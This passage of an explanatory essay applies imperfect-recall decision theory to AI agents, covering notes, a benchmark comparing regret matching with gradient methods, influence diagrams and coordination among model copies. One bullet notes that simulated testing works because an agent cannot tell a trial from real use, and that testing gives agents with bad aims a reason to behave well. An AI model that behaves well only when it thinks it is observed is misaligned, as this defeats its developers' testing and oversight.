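| Nothing, and the agent cannot randomise | Always continue | 1 |
| Nothing, but the agent can randomise | Continue with probability 20/27 | 1.83 |
| Whether there has been an earlier call | Continue at the first call, then with probability 5/9 | 2.78 |
| The number of earlier calls | Continue twice, then exit | 10 |

Only the last kind of note gives this agent perfect recall. With the third, it still cannot tell its second call from its third.

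Notes restore perfect recall if the agent can always reconstruct from them what it knew and did earlier. The agent has to write down what matters before losing it and read the notes before acting, and different histories have to produce different notes. If two histories produce the same summary, they belong to one information set, even if the summary is false about one of them, like the Shangri-La traveller's memory of the mountains. Notes cannot restore perfect recall to a group of copies that act at the same time, because none of them can read what the others did before choosing.

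### Agents that have to forget

A developer cannot always solve the problem by adding notes. Tewolde and colleagues built a set of 61 test problems around reasons for leaving an agent forgetful. The smallest tree has 86 points and the largest about 23 million. There are three types of problem:

- **Simulated testing.** An agent goes through one or more simulated trials, and its developers deploy it only if it behaves as intended. It cannot tell a trial from real use, so the same rule applies to both. This can screen out agents with bad aims and can also give such agents a reason to behave well.
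- **Privacy.** An agent searches a network for suitable people, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable ones but must forget everyone else it has checked, because the fact that someone is unsuitable may be sensitive. The paper compares this to a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss.
- **Random trees.** These have randomly generated structures and payoffs, and check that the results do not depend on a few chosen applications.

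Forgetting to protect privacy can lower an agent's chance of success. Suppose exactly one of three people is suitable, each is equally likely to be the one, and the agent can make two checks. If it remembers the first check, it finds the right person with probability 2/3. If it forgets a miss and always picks the same person, the probability is 1/3. If it forgets but picks uniformly at random each time, the probability is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, the best it can do without memory.

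Tewolde and colleagues compared eight methods for finding good plans. The commercial program Gurobi tries to find an optimal plan and prove that it is optimal. The other seven look only for a CDT equilibrium, a plan the agent can't improve by changing its action on a single visit. Three of them use gradients, repeatedly adjusting the plan in the direction that raises the expected payoff.

The remaining four are versions of regret matching, which game theorists had used mainly for two-player games. For each action at each information set, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current rule. It then gives each action a probability in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. Unlike the gradient methods, it has no step size to tune.

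| Method | Matched the best payoff found by any method | Finished within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad (gradient method with adaptive steps) | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| Regret matching+ | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Predictive regret matching | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Predictive regret matching+ | 70.5% | 80.3% |

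Most problems had a time limit of four hours. The seven faster methods ran from 12 random starting plans, and their reported results are medians. On one testing problem with about 4 million points, regret matching+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45, and both found a plan worth 14.01.

The paper's claim that regret matching is often orders of magnitude faster applies mainly to the comparison with ordinary gradient descent. AMSGrad finished more often than any other method and was the fastest on 38% of the problems, compared with 30% for basic regret matching. But the researchers tried 27 settings of AMSGrad on each problem and reported the best one, and that search would take extra work in practice.

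The faster methods don't always find the best plan. On three random trees with between 24,000 and 42,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time but still found better plans than any of them. In one case it reached 1.00, the highest possible payoff, while none of the others got above 0.95. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems on which all seven faster methods are almost certain to return a very poor plan.

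### One rule for many decisions

In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) represent forgetful agents with influence diagrams instead of decision trees. An influence diagram has a node for each chance event, decision and payoff. Arrows into a chance event or payoff show what it depends on, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when deciding. Fox and colleagues also add a node for each decision rule. A decision rule gives the probabilities of the agent's actions.

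In a diagram of a forgetful agent that makes two decisions, each decision has its own rule, and no arrow carries information from the first decision to the second. If the agent is absent-minded, a single rule has arrows to both decisions, and each arrow represents a separate random draw. The two diagrams can look identical if they leave out the nodes for the rules.

The absent-minded version also suits copies of an AI model, since every call uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Fox and colleagues apply their diagrams to teams, and to agents that choose an action using only the current state of their environment. These agents are absent-minded because they apply the same rule at every step, whatever they have done before.

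The diagram also distinguishes changing the rule, which changes the probabilities at every decision it governs, from changing one decision, which leaves the rule and the other decisions as they were. Theorists disagree about whether the driver at an exit controls the rule or the single decision. With an AI system, the developer or the training process can change the rule, while a single call determines only its own output.

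Fox and colleagues also use a condition weaker than perfect recall, "sufficient recall". Roughly, it holds if the agent's decision rules do not depend on one another in a circle. The stop-or-continue problem fails it, because the best final answer and the best time to continue depend on each other. An agent that forgets only what is irrelevant to its later choices can still have sufficient recall, in which case its designer can work out its rules one at a time.

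Notes can also create a circular dependence between writing and reading. Suppose an agent records what it has seen as "1" or "2" and later has only this note. What "1" means depends on the rule the agent used to write it, and the best rule for writing depends on how the agent will read the note. Notes in plain language reduce this problem because the agent and its later calls already share the language.

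### Should we judge AI agents by whole runs?

For AI agents and teams, *Imperfect-Recall Games* measures an improvement by how much it raises the payoff expected at the outset, because what matters is how well the whole plan performs. The alternative, which the paper calls the "de se" perspective, measures what the agent gains from its present position onward.

Measuring from the outset also has a technical advantage. If a plan never reaches an information set, changing the action there doesn't affect the plan's expected payoff, so we don't need to specify what the agent should believe in a situation to which it assigned zero probability.

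The two measures differ less than they seem to. With thirding beliefs, the gain measured from the outset equals the gain on a single visit times the average number of visits, so the two gains have the same sign whenever the agent has some chance of reaching the information set. A plan therefore passes both tests or neither, if we consider only information sets it can reach and require an exact solution.

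Judging a plan over whole runs and judging it at each decision can lead to different conclusions when we accept approximate solutions, as we usually must with large problems. Suppose an agent controls a chemical plant, an emergency arises in one run in a million, and the wrong response lowers the payoff by 1,000. Correcting the response raises the expected payoff at the outset by only 0.001. A method that ignores possible gains below 0.01 would accept the plan, even though the agent will certainly fail in an emergency. Information sets that the plan never reaches raise a similar concern, because faults and attacks can put an agent in situations its designers had ruled out. Judging by whole runs is still reasonable here, but only if the payoffs reflect how bad the rare failures are and someone checks those situations separately.

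Measuring gains from the outset does not guarantee a good plan either. The forgetful password user's plan to enter L twice passes under both measures.

### Who makes the plan?

The designer can examine the whole problem before the agent starts and choose a rule for every input. If the software supplies the rule at each call, the agent does not need to remember it, and consistency requires only that the agent follow it. In the three-call example, an instruction to continue with probability 20/27 is enough if the model can randomise with that probability.

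**Training** can find a rule without anyone working it out. If it rewards the agent for the payoff of each whole run and changes the agent's weights in small steps, it resembles the gradient methods in the benchmark and can get stuck in the same ways. If the agent in the three-call example starts out continuing only 1% of the time, it will earn something in about one run in 10,000, so training will have very little signal.

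It also matters how the developers average the results. Suppose they credit every call with the final payoff of its run, and then choose the rule with the highest average payoff per call. Every run that earns anything has three calls, and the average number of calls per run is 1 + *c* + *c*². They are therefore maximising

3(10*c*² − 9*c*³)/(1 + *c* + *c*²),

which is highest when *c* is about 0.63. That rule is worth only 1.71 per run, compared with 1.83 for the best one. The developers have counted the longer runs too heavily, which is the mistake Sleeping Beauty makes when she combines thirding beliefs with evidential decision theory.

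The agent may also have to make its own plan during a task. If compaction removes the plan, the agent can try to work it out again from the original description of the problem. This works if there is only one best plan and the agent can identify it each time. The agent needs the original description because a summary of its current position may not be enough to reconstruct how the problem looked at the start.

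### Several equally good plans

In Halpern and Pass's problem with symmetric payoffs, an agent that recomputes its plan can go wrong because several plans are tied for best. Copies can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two copies of a model each save half of a dataset, and the result is usable only if both choose the same file format. Both using format A is as good a plan as both using format B. If each copy picks a format at random, they fail half the time. They could avoid this with a shared rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order.

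Some tasks require copies to act differently. Suppose ten copies with identical inputs each choose one of ten jobs. Their best strategy is to choose at random, which covers only about 6.5 jobs on average. If the developer numbers the copies and tells each to take the job with its own number, they will cover all ten. The copies need the instruction as well as the numbers, because there are over 3.6 million equally good ways to assign the jobs and they must all use the same one.

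A fixed convention is less useful against an opponent who can predict it. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, Bob plays matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. He has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten it. If his confirmation differs from the choice he submitted, he loses. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1.

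| How Bob chooses | Expected payoff against an opponent who knows his method |
|---|---|
| Always heads, both times | −1 |
| A fresh coin toss for each move | −½ |
| One secret coin toss that settles both moves | 0 |

The last method is a mixed strategy, so Bob has to remember the result of the toss. *Imperfect-Recall Games* leaves out mixed strategies because they would give the agent a form of memory. But a developer may be able to send every copy the same secret random number, and then the model of the problem should include that number. Fox and colleagues' diagrams can represent a team that draws a random number at the start, a new one at each decision, or both.

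### The case for judging from where the agent stands

*Imperfect-Recall Games* suggests that the de se perspective, found in the work of Strotz and of Piccione and Rubinstein, may suit people, who can care about how a choice affects their current selves. There are also reasons to want AI agents to take this perspective.

A plan that is best when every copy follows it may be a bad one to follow when some copies do not. Suppose a developer is replacing an old version of the agent in the three-call example, and the old version still handles the other calls. If the old version continues with probability 0.9, exiting at the present call is worth about 2.99 and continuing is worth 1.56. The new version should therefore exit, although the best shared rule would have it continue 74% of the time.

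A defender of judging by whole runs can reply that the tree was wrong because it left out the old version. If the tree had included it, the best plan for the new version would have been to exit. This is correct, but the planner may not have known that the old version would still be running, while the agent may be able to see that it is. More generally, a plan can only cover possibilities that someone thought of, and an agent that evaluates its present choice can respond to the others.

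An agent that reasons from its present position needs beliefs about where it is and what its choice controls, and some combinations of these beliefs lead it to lose money or abandon the best plan. Its developers may find such beliefs hard to inspect, but they can measure a fixed rule's average payoff by running it many times. For situations they can foresee, this favours choosing the rule with the best average payoff over whole runs. The agent's own assessment is most useful when it has evidence that the plan's assumptions are false. A change in how the choice looks once the agent faces it is not enough, because the absent-minded driver already expected that change when planning in the bar.
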